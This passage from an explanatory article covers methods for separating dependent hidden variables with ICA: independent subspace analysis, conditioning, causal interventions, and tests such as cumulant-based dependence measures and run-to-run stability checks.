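Independent subspace analysis can instead recover dependent variables as a group. If position and brightness are dependent but both are independent of the camera's height, the method can isolate the height while leaving position and brightness mixed in one block.

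If the user observes the common cause, they can separate the hidden variables by conditioning on it, much like running ICA on each time segment of a recording. In the evening example, running ICA on only the evening photographs recovers both the lamp and the object, but the user has to know when each photograph was taken.

Both approaches need more data when the mixture is nonlinear. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) studies n dependent hidden variables whose distribution changes with an observed variable, such as a class label. Its theorems require the observed variable to take at least 2n + 1 values with sufficiently different effects, or nine for four hidden variables. If the hidden variables form groups that are independent given the observed variable, each group can be recovered up to an invertible transformation. If the individual variables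 are independent given the observed variable, each one can be recovered separately.

Conditioning on the wrong variable can create dependence, just as deleting images did. Dunion and colleagues' agent chooses actions based on every part of its situation, so conditioning on past actions alone could link otherwise unrelated features. To avoid this, they also conditioned on each feature's own past. In practice, they used only the previous time step, which kept training manageable but weakened the theoretical guarantee.

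They trained agents with this condition on image-based control tasks in which object colours were correlated with properties such as joint positions. When the correlations changed, the agents' average reward was 77% higher than that of agents trained with the same algorithm but without the condition. This shows that conditional independence can be useful during training, but they didn't test ICA on a finished network.

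### Using interventions

If one hidden variable affects another, they may be dependent under every natural condition. For example, someone might adjust the lamp according to where the object is. Putting the lamp on a random timer removes this dependence, and ICA can then separate position from brightness in the new images.

In *Causal Component Analysis*, Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) develop this idea for nonlinear mixtures. They assume the user knows which hidden variables affect which others, and which variable each intervention changes. A perfect intervention, like the timer, removes all influence of other variables on its target. An imperfect one changes how the target responds to its causes but leaves some of their influence in place. In both cases, the target's new behaviour must differ enough from the old.

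The table shows their results for a chain in which s₁ affects s₂ and s₂ affects s₃. Each output is an unknown function of the variables listed.

| Available interventions | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imperfect intervention per variable | s₁ | s₁, s₂ | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
| One perfect intervention per variable | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| One perfect intervention on s₁, three on s₂ and s₃ together | s₁ | s₂, s₃ | s₂, s₃ |

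If any variable that has a cause lacks an intervention, perfect interventions on all the others don't guarantee that the variables can be recovered separately. Without any causal links, the variables are independent and one fewer intervention is enough. In simulations, Liang and colleagues compared their method with a version that wrongly assumed there were no causal links. The difference in how well the two methods recovered the variables grew as the links became stronger.

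The required interventions are easiest to perform in a simulator or a laboratory. Someone analysing a language model trained on existing text can't randomise the situations that the text describes.

### Checking the outputs

A user can test ICA's outputs for remaining dependence by checking whether their squares are correlated. The test uses squares because whitening has already removed any correlation between the outputs themselves. In the evening example, the sum is zero exactly when the difference isn't, so their squares have a correlation of −1. To see how much apparent dependence arises by chance, the user can shuffle each output separately across the images and repeat the calculation. Tests on pairs can miss dependence among three or more outputs.

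Ribot and colleagues use a broader measure based on all the fourth-order cumulants of the outputs. Cumulants that involve more than one output are zero when the outputs are independent, so the measure is the share, from 0 to 1, that these cumulants make up of the total size of all the fourth-order cumulants. For the triangle in the selection example, it is 0.5 at every rotation, which correctly indicates that no rotation can make the outputs independent.

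They also applied the measure to a recording of brain activity from 64 electrodes, reduced to five principal components. The principal components scored 0.97, the best of 50 FastICA runs scored 0.69, and the lowest score from any method was 0.54. A lot of dependence therefore remained after ICA. The corresponding measure for pairwise mean independence fell to 0.09, which suggests that this weaker assumption suits the recording better, although a weaker assumption is always easier to satisfy.

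The other main check is whether ICA finds the same directions each time it is run. Running it from different random starts shows whether it stops at different local optima. Running it on different samples of the data shows which directions depend on sampling error, and would reveal the arbitrary angle in the selection example. Neither would catch the failure in the evening example, because ICA returns the same sum and difference every time. Separately trained networks can also agree on the wrong directions, because all of them may have learned from data with the same correlations.

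Outputs can pass all these checks and still not be the variables that the user wants. Suppose the object's position p is non-Gaussian with unit variance, and the lamp's brightness is

q = 0.8p + 0.6e,

where e is an independent, non-Gaussian influence, also with unit variance. The correlation between position and brightness is 0.8. A linear mixture of p and q is also a linear mixture of p and e, so ICA returns p and e. These outputs are truly independent, and with enough data they are the same for every sample, random start and network that achieves linear recovery. But e has a correlation of only 0.6 with the brightness. The average match is 0.8, below the bound of 0.89.

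We can't tell from the representations alone that the user wanted q rather than e, but an intervention can distinguish the two. If someone moves the object by one unit and holds the brightness fixed, p rises by 1, so e must fall by 1.33. Both outputs change even though only the object moved, so the second output can't be the brightness.
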